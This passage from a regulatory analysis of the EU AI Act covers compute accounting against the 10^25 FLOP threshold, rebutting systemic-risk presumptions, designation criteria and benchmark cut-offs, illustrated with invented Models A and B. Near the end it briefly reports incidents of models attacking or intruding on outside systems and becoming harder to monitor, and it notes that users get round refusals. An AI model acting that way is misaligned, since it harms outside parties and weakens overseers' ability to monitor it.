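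But the Commission also excludes failed experiments in generating synthetic data if the developer discards the results. A developer that made the 10 trillion tokens in ten batches and kept one could call the other nine failed experiments. The Commission could answer that they were discarded samples, and the guidelines don't settle which description is right. The best evidence would be records made at the time showing why the developer rejected each batch.

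These quantities can be large. Epoch AI, in an essay written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of that model's pretraining compute, though it calls phi-4 an extreme case. Adding the same share would bring Model B to about 1.1 × 10^25. The data for phi-4 came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. A developer that buys data from another company's closed model usually doesn't know how many parameters that model has, so it has to guess part of its own compute total.

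Exclusions can also bring a model below the threshold. During training, a model stores intermediate results for use when its parameters are adjusted. Some developers save memory by discarding these results and recalculating them. If Model A's chips had repeated every prediction step in this way, a quarter of their operations would have been recomputation, and excluding it would reduce the total from 1.4 × 10^25 to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. Excluding another 10^24 FLOP for evaluations run on the same chips would reduce it to 9.5 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, so the developer would have no presumption to rebut. We assume here that neither happened and that 1.4 × 10^25 is the right total.

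Excluding reward models is harder to defend. Epoch AI points out that the quality of a reward model directly affects what a model learns, and that OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models for the company's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Developers may generate millions of answers to train a reward model, and none of that compute has to be included in the total. The guidelines also don't specify whether the compute for running a trained reward model counts, though under the general rule it probably does.

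### The 30% margin

The Commission measures the margin from the reported figure, so if a developer reports R, the true total can be anywhere from 0.7 × R to 1.3 × R. That range includes 10^25 whenever R is between 10^25 ÷ 1.3 and 10^25 ÷ 0.7, or roughly 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25. A model in this band could be on either side of the line, and all the examples so far are in it.

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Lowest total within the margin | Highest total within the margin |
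|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.4 × 10^25 | 9.8 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Model B | 9.0 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Model B after further training | 1.02 × 10^25 | 7.1 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |

The guidelines have no special rule for the band. A provider whose estimate is above 10^25 should notify, and one whose estimate is below should keep monitoring. This would work reasonably well if every provider used its central estimate, but the wording only requires the provider to judge that its figure is accurate within 30%. Read literally, that would let a developer that believes its true total is 1.25 × 10^25 use an estimate of 9.8 × 10^24, because adding 30% to that figure gives 1.27 × 10^25. Doing so would be risky, since the guidelines can't change the Act and the Act's presumption depends on the compute actually used. The Commission could remove this option by asking for a central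 estimate with a range around it.

Rounding causes a smaller problem. Notifications give compute to two significant figures, so Model B after its further training appears as 1.0 × 10^25. A model at 9.96 × 10^24 would round to the same number. The presumption applies only above 10^25, so an official who sees 1.0 × 10^25 can't tell whether the model is over the threshold. A developer that rounds before comparing may wrongly conclude that its model isn't. Developers should compare the unrounded figure with the threshold and round only when filling in the notification.

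A 30% margin can also exceed the compute used for the training that matters most. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. The extra training for reasoning likely used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Yet o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, while GPT-4o scored 48%. Part of the gap comes from o1 taking longer on each answer.

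### Two other ways to count

Erben and colleagues propose an "inclusionary by-default" approach, which would count computation that directly updates the final model's parameters and computation that produces training material tied to the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and learning from it about 10^11, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute. Their approach includes the self-play because the games were useful mainly to that program at that stage of its training.

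The same test leaves out most synthetic data, because other developers could reuse it. This exclusion makes the proposal narrower than its name suggests and conflicts with recital 111, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. Erben and colleagues acknowledge the conflict, and the Commission followed the recital on this point.

They would also require both estimates and use their geometric mean, the square root of their product. With a hardware estimate of 1.26 × 10^25, Model B would be at about 1.06 × 10^25, above the line. Requiring both figures would improve on the guidelines by stopping developers from picking the more convenient one. The averaging rule isn't finished, however, because the body of the JRC report specifies a geometric mean and its annex a harmonic one. For estimates of 8.0 × 10^24 and 1.26 × 10^25, the geometric mean is just over 10^25 and the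 harmonic mean is 9.8 × 10^24, which puts them on opposite sides of the line.

Their third rule would let developers leave out operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. Model B's further training is 12% of its total, so its developer could apparently leave it out and stay at 9.0 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues defend this tolerance by arguing that thresholds sort models by factors of ten. That is a fair argument for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but it's less persuasive when a provider on the wrong side of the line can face a heavy fine.

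Their treatment of very low precision would produce a much wider gap. For models that store each parameter in a single bit, they suggest that the factor of six could fall to as little as 0.16, which would put Model B at 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. They derive the figure from the energy each operation uses, but an operation that uses less energy is still an operation, so the Commission's rule of counting them all equally is better here.

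Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, worry more about developers moving work into categories that don't count. They would count all the compute a developer uses on a project, including compute used on abandoned versions. They object to guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, that excludes discarded versions and recomputation. The Commission's exclusions are similar to the Forum's on both points.

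Suppose a developer trains three candidate models, each with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and releases the best. Casper and colleagues would count 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission would probably count 4 × 10^24, treating the other two training runs as only informing the developer's staff, although its reasoning about discarded samples could support the higher figure.

| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
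|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Counted, with discarded samples | Excluded if other models could reuse it | Counted |
| Abandoned versions | Excluded if they only taught staff something | Excluded | Counted |
| Evaluations | Excluded | Excluded | Counted, unless done only to reduce risks to society |
| Training reward models | Excluded | Excluded, unless the two models train each other | Counted |
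| Fine-tuning done only for safety | Counted | Counted | Excluded, with a written justification |
| Another developer's open model, used as a starting point | Counted | Counted; if several are combined, only the largest | Excluded |

Counting the whole project makes the total harder to manipulate, but it makes early notification less reliable, because a developer can't know at the outset how many versions it will abandon. Totals would also rise for almost every developer, so a threshold of 10^25 would cover more models than it does now. A legislature that adopted this way of counting would have to set the threshold again.

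The two proposals also differ on safety training. Casper and colleagues would exempt it so that developers aren't penalised for, say, making a model refuse criminal requests. Erben and colleagues would count it, because safety techniques can also make a model more capable and the two effects are hard to separate. Ordinary fine-tuning usually takes only about 1% of pretraining compute, so the exemption is unlikely to be worth the disputes it would cause, except for models almost exactly on the line.

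Casper and colleagues would allow reasonable estimates too, but would require an itemised report that an auditor could check, with a reason for every estimate and exclusion. The Commission asks for only the total and a description of the method in a notification, and expects providers to keep a record of their assumptions. An itemised report for Model B would list 9.0 × 10^24 for pretraining, 1.2 × 10^24 for further training, the compute for any private synthetic data, and each item left out. An official who disagreed with an exclusion could add it back and see whether the model had crossed the threshold. Developers can't count the operations behind data bought from a closed model, but they can base an estimate on the price paid, which an auditor can check against the invoice.

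## Contesting the classification of a model above the EU line

Model A took 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the AI Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities, and its developer faces the heaviest duties. The developer can argue under Article 52(1) to (3) that the presumption is wrong for this model. It has to make the argument when it notifies the Commission, often before the model exists, and it has to carry out those duties until the Commission agrees. The European Commission's *Article 52* page, current to 27 July 2026, shows no changes from the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 package that postponed some other parts of the Act.

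### Notifying before training

A provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission once it knows that its model will cross the threshold. The Commission therefore expects providers to notify it before training if their first estimate is above the threshold.

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 Model A's developer settles its plan to train on 4,096 chips for 80 days, starting on 1 April. It should notify by 15 March. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), time limits in the Act start on the next working day, but a developer that waits until the last permitted day may still breach Article 52(1), which also requires it to notify "without delay".

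Providers submit the notification through EU SEND, a secure platform for sending documents to the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page. The arguments against classification belong in the same submission, because Article 52(2) lets a provider present them "with its notification" and provides no later opportunity. It's unclear whether the Commission would refuse arguments that arrived a month later. Two weeks is too short to build a good case from scratch, so the provider should prepare it while planning the training run.

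A provider has to notify the Commission even if it is sure its model is weak. If the Commission discovers an unreported model above the threshold, it can classify the model itself and fine the provider. The provider's duties then apply from the day the model crossed the threshold.

### What to put in the file

Providers contesting a classification should include actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises them to add anything else that bears on the model's capabilities. The Commission's guidelines list the kinds of information in the left-hand column below but don't explain how each one helps.

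| Information | How it helps officials judge the model |
|---|---|
| Achieved or forecast benchmark results | They allow a direct comparison with the most advanced models |
| Architecture, number of parameters, number of training examples | Officials can check the compute estimate and compare the model with others of its size |
| Data curation and processing | Better data can make a model stronger than its compute suggests, and missing subjects can leave it weaker |
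| Training techniques | Reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability for little compute |
| Input and output types | A model that only handles text can't do some of what the best models do |
| Expected tool use | A model that can search the web or run code will solve more tasks than it can alone |
| Expected context length, meaning how much text the model can take in at once | A longer context allows longer tasks, such as work on a large body of code |

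Model A doesn't exist yet in March, so its developer has to forecast its capabilities. The usual method is a scaling analysis, in which a developer trains smaller versions of the model, tests them and extends the trend. Suppose versions trained with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP score 28%, 36% and 44% on a hard science test, a gain of eight points for each tenfold increase in compute. Model A will use 14 times as much compute as the largest of them, so extending the trend gives it a score of about 53%. If the best models score 90%, Model A should score far below them.

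The forecast is reliable only if the trend holds, but scores on a single benchmark often rise unevenly, and the small versions' results don't reflect training that the developer plans to add later. A 29-point gain, like the one from GPT-4o to o1 on GPQA Diamond, would raise Model A's score from 53% to 82% and shrink its gap to the best models from 37 points to eight.

The developer should therefore describe its planned post-training and forecast the model's score afterward. If it plans no reasoning training, it should note this in the file, because the Commission's decision may depend on it. The forecast should also assume the tools and context length customers will get, because scores for the bare model alone don't show how the product will perform.

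Actual results are better evidence than forecasts, so the developer should send them as soon as it has them. A low score may only mean that the developer tested the model badly or chose not to look for its best performance. A persuasive file would therefore give the exact test conditions and results on several benchmarks, including some run by outsiders. The Commission requires none of this, but it would help answer the objection that the developer benefits from a low score on its own test.

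### The standard of proof

To contest the classification under Article 52(2), a provider must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, although above the line, "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The European Commission puts the burden of producing evidence on the provider and considers whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so the challenge fails if the evidence leaves real doubt either way.

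The word "manifestly" appears in the guidelines but not in Article 52. A developer that lost after showing its model was probably weak could argue in court that the Commission had demanded more than the Act does. The Commission could reply that "exceptionally" in Article 52 already signals a high bar. It could also point to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms, which uses the same test and has already been interpreted by EU judges. The Commission has the better argument, though no court has ruled on it for AI models.

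Model A should meet the standard if its results match the forecast. Its developer can cite a 37-point gap on one test and similar gaps on others. Model B would be in a much weaker position if its developer trained it further, to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, because it matches the best models on some tasks. It would be only slightly over the threshold, which would help its case, since the Commission takes into account how far a model exceeds the threshold.

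The legal definition leaves open whether matching the most advanced models on some tasks is enough to meet it. The Commission hasn't specified how many tasks are required, how to measure a match, or which models count as the most advanced. A developer has to choose its own comparison and hope officials accept it. The Commission could remove much of the guesswork by naming a few reference models and benchmarks and updating them every few months.

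Low training compute is weak evidence on its own that a model isn't among the best. Model A's developer might argue that its model used far less compute than the largest training runs, but some Claude models have advanced the frontier on less than 10^26 FLOP.

The standard for high-impact capabilities also changes over time, because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. If Model A's developer notifies in March and releases the model in September, the Commission will compare the finished model's expected abilities with the best models of March, which newer models will probably have surpassed by September. Notifying early therefore makes the comparison slightly harder for the developer, and notifying late would make it easier. The two-week limit and the threat of a fine are the main protections against late notification.

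### Why safety measures do not count

The Commission won't exempt a model because its provider has trained it to refuse dangerous requests or put filters around it. In its view, a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. The provider can count the safeguards towards that duty.

This rule makes sense because if the Commission exempted a model for its filters, the provider would no longer be legally required to maintain them. Users also find ways round refusals, and can often train them out of open models they download. A model's lack of ability is more durable and doesn't depend on the provider's continued good behaviour.

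The rule is still hard to reconcile with the wording of the Act. The test in Article 52(2) is whether the model presents systemic risks, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* accepts that a provider can show that its model does not present them "for other reasons" than a lack of high-impact capabilities. With safeguards excluded, few such reasons remain. A provider might argue that its model has very limited reach, since the Act defines systemic risk partly by how widely harm can spread. The Commission gives no example of such an argument that would succeed.

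Filtering the training data is a harder case. Suppose a developer removes detailed material about pathogens before training, and the finished model knows little about them. The filtering is both a safety measure, which the Commission excludes, and data curation, which the Commission invites providers to describe. It is sensible to ignore the developer's motive and check whether the model really lacks the ability. Testers should also try to restore the ability with a small amount of further training, because a gap that anyone can easily fill offers little protection.

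The exclusion is justified for refusals and filters. Critics can fairly object that a company that spends heavily on safeguards gets the same classification as one that spends nothing. But the careful company should find the heavier duties cheaper to meet, because it has already done some of the work. The Commission also expects a provider's measures to be proportionate to the risk. The exclusion doesn't weaken the case of Model A's developer, which rests on what the model can't do.

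### While the Commission decides

The Commission decides whether to accept the arguments and must give reasons. If it plans to reject them, it must first send the provider a draft decision and let the provider respond and see the file, except for other people's confidential information. Model A's developer could use its response to replace forecasts with actual results.

Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for the Commission's decision. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles everyone to have the EU institutions handle their affairs within a reasonable time, but that is a vague protection for a company with a release date. Any delay also keeps the provider under the heavier duties for longer, because submitting arguments doesn't suspend them and an acceptance takes effect only when the Commission informs the provider.

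Assume that Model A's training runs at a steady pace and that the Commission accepts the arguments on 1 September.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Model A's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer settles its training plan | It knows the model will cross the line and must notify |
| 15 March | The developer notifies and submits its arguments | The Commission can start its assessment |
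| 1 April | Training starts | The model is still below 10^25 FLOP |
| 28 May | Training compute passes 10^25 FLOP | The heavier duties begin |
| 20 June | Training ends at 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP | The duties continue |
| 1 September | The Commission informs the developer that it accepts the arguments | The heavier duties end |

The developer has to meet the heavier duties for a little over three months, and the acceptance doesn't erase any breach during that time. If the Commission had decided within ten weeks of the notification, the developer could have avoided those duties. Early notification therefore has an advantage, though it makes the comparison with frontier models a little harder.

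If the Commission instead rejects the arguments on 1 September, the duties apply from 28 May, so a developer that did nothing while it waited would have been in breach since then. The safest course is to start the required evaluations at once, which should also produce the best evidence for the file.

Model A's developer should wait for the decision before releasing the model openly, or prepare to comply in full. If it published the parameters in July and lost its challenge in September, it would have systemic-risk duties for a model it could no longer withdraw from people who had downloaded it.

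### After the decision

If the Commission accepts a provider's challenge, the model goes back to being an ordinary general-purpose model with lighter duties. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that the decision relied on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then reject the challenge.

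The Commission treats later versions from the same provider as the same model, so an update doesn't automatically end the exemption. Suppose Model A's developer adds reasoning training in October and the score on the science test rises from 53% to 75%. The forecast that the Commission accepted is no longer accurate, and the developer should notify again. A small update that makes the model more polite wouldn't require a new notification. The Commission hasn't explained where between these cases a change becomes substantial, so it makes sense for a developer to propose its own trigger in the original file, such as a rise of ten points on any benchmark it relied on.

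Even if the Commission accepts a provider's arguments against classification, it can later designate the same model under the separate criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's impact as well as its capabilities.

The Act lets providers request reassessment six months after a designation under Article 52(4), but it gives no such right to providers whose arguments the Commission rejected under Article 52(3). Model A could fall several years behind the frontier and still be classified, unless the Commission chose to reassess it. A model covered by the presumption is probably less likely to deserve the classification than one that officials designated individually, so it makes little sense to give its provider fewer chances to have the classification removed.

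### Courts and fines

A provider can challenge a rejection before the EU's General Court, normally within two months. The provider's duties continue in the meantime unless the court suspends the decision. EU judges usually leave complex technical assessments to the Commission, but they check its facts, reasoning and procedure. Model A's developer would have a stronger case if the Commission had ignored the developer's test results than if it had read them and drawn a different conclusion.

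If the Commission doesn't answer, the developer can formally call on it to act, and can sue if it has taken no position within two months. The model may already be on sale by then.

Acceptances will face much less scrutiny than rejections. The developer has no reason to sue, and a rival or campaign group would struggle to show that the decision affected it directly enough to bring a case. Officials who accept weak arguments are therefore unlikely to have to defend the decision in court, so it is more important that they publish their reasons.

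The Act's fines apply to missed notifications and to breaches of the heavier duties. They also apply to false, incomplete or misleading answers to a Commission information request, and to refusing access to a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Officials who doubt a claim in a rebuttal could repeat the question in a formal request, so that a false answer would clearly expose the developer to a fine.

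Under the European Commission regulation on fine proceedings, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings, and the provider gets at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct ended. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, and the period pauses while a case is before the EU courts. These rules don't apply to the hearing on a draft rejection, for which the Commission has set no minimum reply time.

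The same regulation lets the Commission order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a fine proceeding if it sees an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, objected to the draft version of this power in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026). It argued that the AI Act gives the Commission such powers only over AI systems, that an order against a model could disrupt many products built on it, and that the draft gave providers no right to be heard. The final text kept the power without adding a hearing.

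The objection about hearings is the strongest, since a provider might lose its market before it could reply. The association has a narrower point about the scope of the Commission's powers, because the Act lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall general-purpose models, though usually after a dialogue with the provider. A pending rebuttal does not protect a provider from an interim order. Model A's developer is unlikely to face one, but it has another reason to keep meeting its duties while it waits.

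### Practice up to December 2026

The Commission has been able to decide these cases since 2 August 2025, a year before it could fine providers. Providers that were already training or planning systemic-risk models for later release had to notify the Commission within two weeks of that date. The Commission reports that its AI Office has since received information from providers and held technical discussions with them about compliance.

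It's unclear whether any provider has successfully rebutted the presumption. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, but as of early December 2026 no such list seems to be public. The Act doesn't require the Commission to publish rebuttal decisions, so outsiders might learn of a successful rebuttal only by noticing that a large model was missing from the list, which they can't do without a list. Model A's developer has no precedents to follow and no official set of advanced models to compare its model with.

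Enforcement has been more visible. The Commission's powers to demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, dates the AI Office's first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's date of 29 August must be too late, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported the requests on 26 August. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had sent them to more than 30 companies, which it didn't name (Boursorama, *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, 2026).

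Some requests concerned safety and security, and others copyright and transparency. Mätzler writes that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their heavier duties, and that the AI Office now expects companies to have checked whether their models meet the criteria. Cornelißen reports that the requests went mainly to companies that weren't yet in informal contact with the office. A developer above the threshold that never submitted a notification could easily be among the recipients, and it would have to answer truthfully or risk a second fine.

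A request isn't a finding that a company broke the law. The Commission was still reviewing the replies in October, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had attacked or intruded on outside systems, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

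Before the powers took effect, campaigners had urged the Commission to use them early. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which signed the appeal, says regulators should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Quick decisions on weak models like Model A would help them do this, because each accepted challenge would leave the AI Office with one fewer model to supervise closely.

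Quick decisions are safe only if officials can check what developers tell them. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, Members of the European Parliament and researchers warn that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results, the two main parts of a rebuttal.

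The Commission already has much of the legal power it would need. When it evaluates a model, it can demand access to the parameters and source code, and as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also appoint independent experts, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announcement describes a scientific panel of 60. Fully evaluating every contested model would take too long, so officials could rerun a few of the benchmarks in each file, using the tools and settings that customers will get, and investigate further only if they get clearly higher scores than the developer did.

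## Bringing in a model below the line, and letting it out again

Model B took 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so its developer has no presumption to rebut and no reason to notify the Commission. The model may still belong in the systemic-risk class. The European Commission's *Article 51* page shows that a model with high-impact capabilities has systemic risk regardless of how much compute it took to train. But until the Commission adopts official benchmarks, its guidelines treat only compute figures as a reason to notify, so the Commission has to find and designate models like B itself.

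### Who can start a designation

Article 52(4) lets the Commission designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, the 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. The provider's heavier duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision.

According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for classification. The alert must include the facts and the panel's reasons. The European Union's *Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires support from a simple majority of members, or 31 votes on a full panel. Members can later correct or withdraw the alert.

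Oddly, Article 52(4) refers only to alerts about a concrete risk. An alert that Model B is as capable as the best models would fall under the other ground. This should rarely matter, because the Commission can use the panel's evidence to act on its own initiative.

An alert doesn't bind the Commission. The Commission informs the AI Board, where the member states are represented, and can then question the developer or evaluate the model. The majority rule prevents one alarmed expert from issuing an alert alone, but it may cause delays in an emergency, since most members have jobs in universities and would have to agree on incomplete evidence.

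The panel's members took office in June 2026, and the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says they were still scoping their initial work in late November. It mentions no qualified alert, and the Commission doesn't appear to have designated any model so far.

### The seven criteria

Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced as the European Union's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), lists what the Commission must consider. Suppose Model B handles only text and code and has 12,000 business customers and 2 million registered end-users in the EU.

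| Criterion | What can be measured | What needs judgement | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | The exact number | How much size matters | 10^11 |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | Size, in tokens | Quality | 1.5 × 10^13 tokens |
| (c) Training compute, or its cost, duration or energy use | An estimate | Which activities to count, near the line | 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
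| (d) Types of input and output | The types | Which types are dangerous, such as biological sequences | Text and code |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including adaptability, autonomy and access to tools | Test scores | Which tests to use, and how much autonomy is too much | Matches the best models on some tasks |
| (f) Impact on the EU market through reach | Number of business users | Whether the impact is high, if there are fewer than 10,000 | 12,000 businesses |
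| (g) Registered end-users | Their number | How many is a lot | 2 million |

The Act does not weight the criteria or set a minimum score. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page calls for an "overall assessment", so the Commission can designate a model that scores low on several criteria. The first three criteria mostly describe what went into a model, and they would make Model B look less capable than it is. Criterion (e) comes closest to the question the Commission has to answer. The Commission also accepts that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

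The Commission can amend the annex, and it can add benchmarks to Article 51 by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Under its reading of the notification rule, an official benchmark could oblige Model B's developer to notify the Commission, so officials would no longer have to find the model themselves.

### Turning "most advanced" into a number

To apply the Act's "match or exceed" definition of high-impact capabilities, an official needs a set of tests, a way to combine the results and a cut-off. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a report for the Joint Research Centre, provides all three. Hobbhahn now sits on the scientific panel.

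The study tested 33 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions across academic subjects), GPQA Diamond, the hardest level of MATH, and HumanEval (short programming tasks). A full version would add tests of models working as agents, fixing software or building machine-learning systems.

To combine the scores, they use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of scores that best spreads the models apart. They first rescale each benchmark so that one with widely scattered results doesn't dominate. The resulting sum captured 69% of the variation among the models. With each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula is:

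Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

Ten more percentage points on GPQA Diamond therefore add about 0.33. After rescaling, the four benchmarks carry nearly equal weight, between 23% and 26% each, so a plain average would rank the models similarly. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend a simple average like this if the regulator wants something easy to explain.

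The cut-off is the score of a reference model at the edge of the most advanced group. In the example, the reference is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, and nine of the 33 models reached that level. Only two would have reached the cut-off if the reference had been o1-preview, which scored 2.79. The formula can rank models, but the regulator still has to decide where the frontier begins. Llama 3.1 405B scored only 0.52, although its training compute far exceeds the EU threshold, so the same method could help a developer show that a model above the compute line is weak.

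To spare weaker models the full set of tests, the report proposes three steps, with percentages that are only illustrative:

1. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro leaves the process.
2. The remaining models take GPQA Diamond and MATH, where the minimum scores are 40% and 45%.
3. Those still left take the other tests, and the regulator compares their combined score with the cut-off.

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose updating the benchmarks, cut-offs and test instructions every six months, and retiring a benchmark once the top three models come within one percentage point of its ceiling. They already suspected in 2025 that HumanEval had reached that point, so the Commission can't adopt the 2025 list unchanged.

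The report calls its figures a proof of concept, and some of them are clearly wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from the bottom because it kept running out of tokens before it answered. A regulator who relied on that run would have exempted it. The ranking was fairly stable when the researchers removed any one benchmark, but close cases are still uncertain. Mistral Large missed the cut-off by 0.05, and scoring 1.6 percentage points higher on GPQA Diamond would have closed the gap. When a model is near the cut-off, the Commission would do better to repeat the tests and look at the other criteria than to base its decision on such a small gap.

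### An average or the best domain

The method measures general ability, but Model B is stronger in some domains than in others. Suppose the Commission tests Model B in four domains against a reference model, the weakest of the models it counts as most advanced. The scores are invented.

| Domain | Model A | Model B | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 53% | 70% | 84% |
| Mathematics | 50% | 72% | 86% |
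| Software engineering | 45% | 58% | 76% |
| Finding security flaws | 41% | 81% | 78% |
| Average | 47% | 70% | 81% |
| Matches the reference on average? | No | No | |
| Matches it in at least one domain? | No | Yes | |

Model A fails both tests. Model B fails by 11 points if the Commission compares averages, and passes if the Commission looks at the best domain. Adjusting the weights wouldn't fix the average, because security would need about 84% of the total weight to close the gap. Testing in steps could be worse. If the first step were the science test with a minimum of 75%, Model B would drop out before anyone measured its ability to find security flaws.

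In the JRC data, GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, also scored higher than GPT-4o on both GPQA Diamond and MATH. But it scored 63% on MMLU-Pro, so it would have been dropped at the first step.

An average score suits the Act's focus on general-purpose models, and a single lucky or faulty result can't change it much. But it misses a model that is strong in only one area. Model B's mediocre mathematics doesn't make it less useful to a criminal who wants to break into a hospital's network.

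Judging a model by its best domain catches specialists but also produces false alarms, because the more domains the Commission tests, the more likely a mediocre model is to match the frontier in one of them. Bad data makes this worse. The JRC table gives Llama 2 7B, a small, old model, 73.3% on MATH, just ahead of o1-preview. That figure must come from a faulty run or from the statistical method the researchers used to fill gaps in the table. The combined score still put the model near the bottom, but a best-domain test would have put it level with the frontier.

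The Commission could use both tests, with the best-domain test limited to a short list of dangerous abilities. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model that matched the best models at finding security flaws would come in once a second run had confirmed the result, but matching them at translating poetry would not be enough. The wording of Article 51(1)(b) leaves room for this, since it requires capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to high-impact capabilities, having regard to all the criteria. The Commission would have to defend its choice in its reasons, and a developer could argue that equivalence in one domain isn't enough.

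### Designation because of reach

Model B has 12,000 business customers, above the annex's figure of 10,000, so the Commission must presume that its reach gives it a high impact on the EU market. Whether that would be enough for designation without strong capabilities is open to dispute. Article 51 allows designation for an equivalent "impact", and a recital treats significant reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But the Act's definition of systemic risk covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models, which suggests that reach alone is not enough.

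In another report for the JRC, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue that wide use creates risks even when a model isn't advanced. A chatbot with a slight political or cultural bias does little harm to one user, but across millions of users it can shift what a society believes. They think these harms are less severe than those from frontier capabilities but are almost certainly happening already.

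Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, and would count those who send it more than a set number of requests in a month. Companies that offer a model through an app or a programming interface would report the figures monthly, and the regulator would add them up for each model. This matters most for open models, whose developers can't see who uses copies hosted by others. They reject downloads and news coverage as substitutes because neither shows how many people use a model. They also reject surveys, because users seldom know which model is behind a product.

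Their suggested trigger is in the millions of users, far above the annex's 10,000 businesses. The annex also counts businesses to which a model "has been made available" rather than users, so a model on a popular cloud platform might qualify even if hardly anyone there used it. Counting active users would give a better picture of Model B's influence. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the Act lets the Commission demand monthly reports.

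Designating a model on reach alone would also impose duties that fit badly. Most of the commitments in the draft code of practice that Röttger and colleagues examined could apply to bias, but protecting a model's parameters from theft does not reduce it. Reach is more useful as a supporting reason, because a flaw-finding ability like Model B's is more worrying in a product that thousands of companies can use than in a laboratory prototype.

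### The way out

Suppose the Commission informs Model B's developer of the model's designation on 3 May 2027. Under Article 52(5), the developer can ask for reassessment from 3 November 2027. Its request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". If the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation on 1 February 2028, the developer can ask again from 1 August.

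The most likely new reason is that other models have improved. If the reference model's score for finding security flaws rises from 78% to 90% while Model B stays at 81%, Model B no longer matches the frontier in any area. The JRC report's six-monthly updates would fit this timetable, because a designated developer could check each new cut-off to see whether it had a case. Releasing Model B from designation makes sense if attackers can already get more help from stronger models, but less sense if those models are closely guarded and Model B is free to download.

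A model often gains users as it gets older and cheaper, which can work against the developer. The reassessment covers all the Annex XIII criteria, so the Commission could keep the designation because of Model B's customers even if the original decision relied on test scores. More training could also defeat the purpose of a request, because it might take Model B over the compute threshold, and the developer would then have to rebut the presumption as well.

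| | Rebuttal, for a model above the line | Reassessment, for a designated model |
|---|---|---|
| Burden at the start | The provider must disprove the presumption | The Commission must justify the designation |
| Earliest date for the provider's case | With its notification, often before training | Six months after designation |
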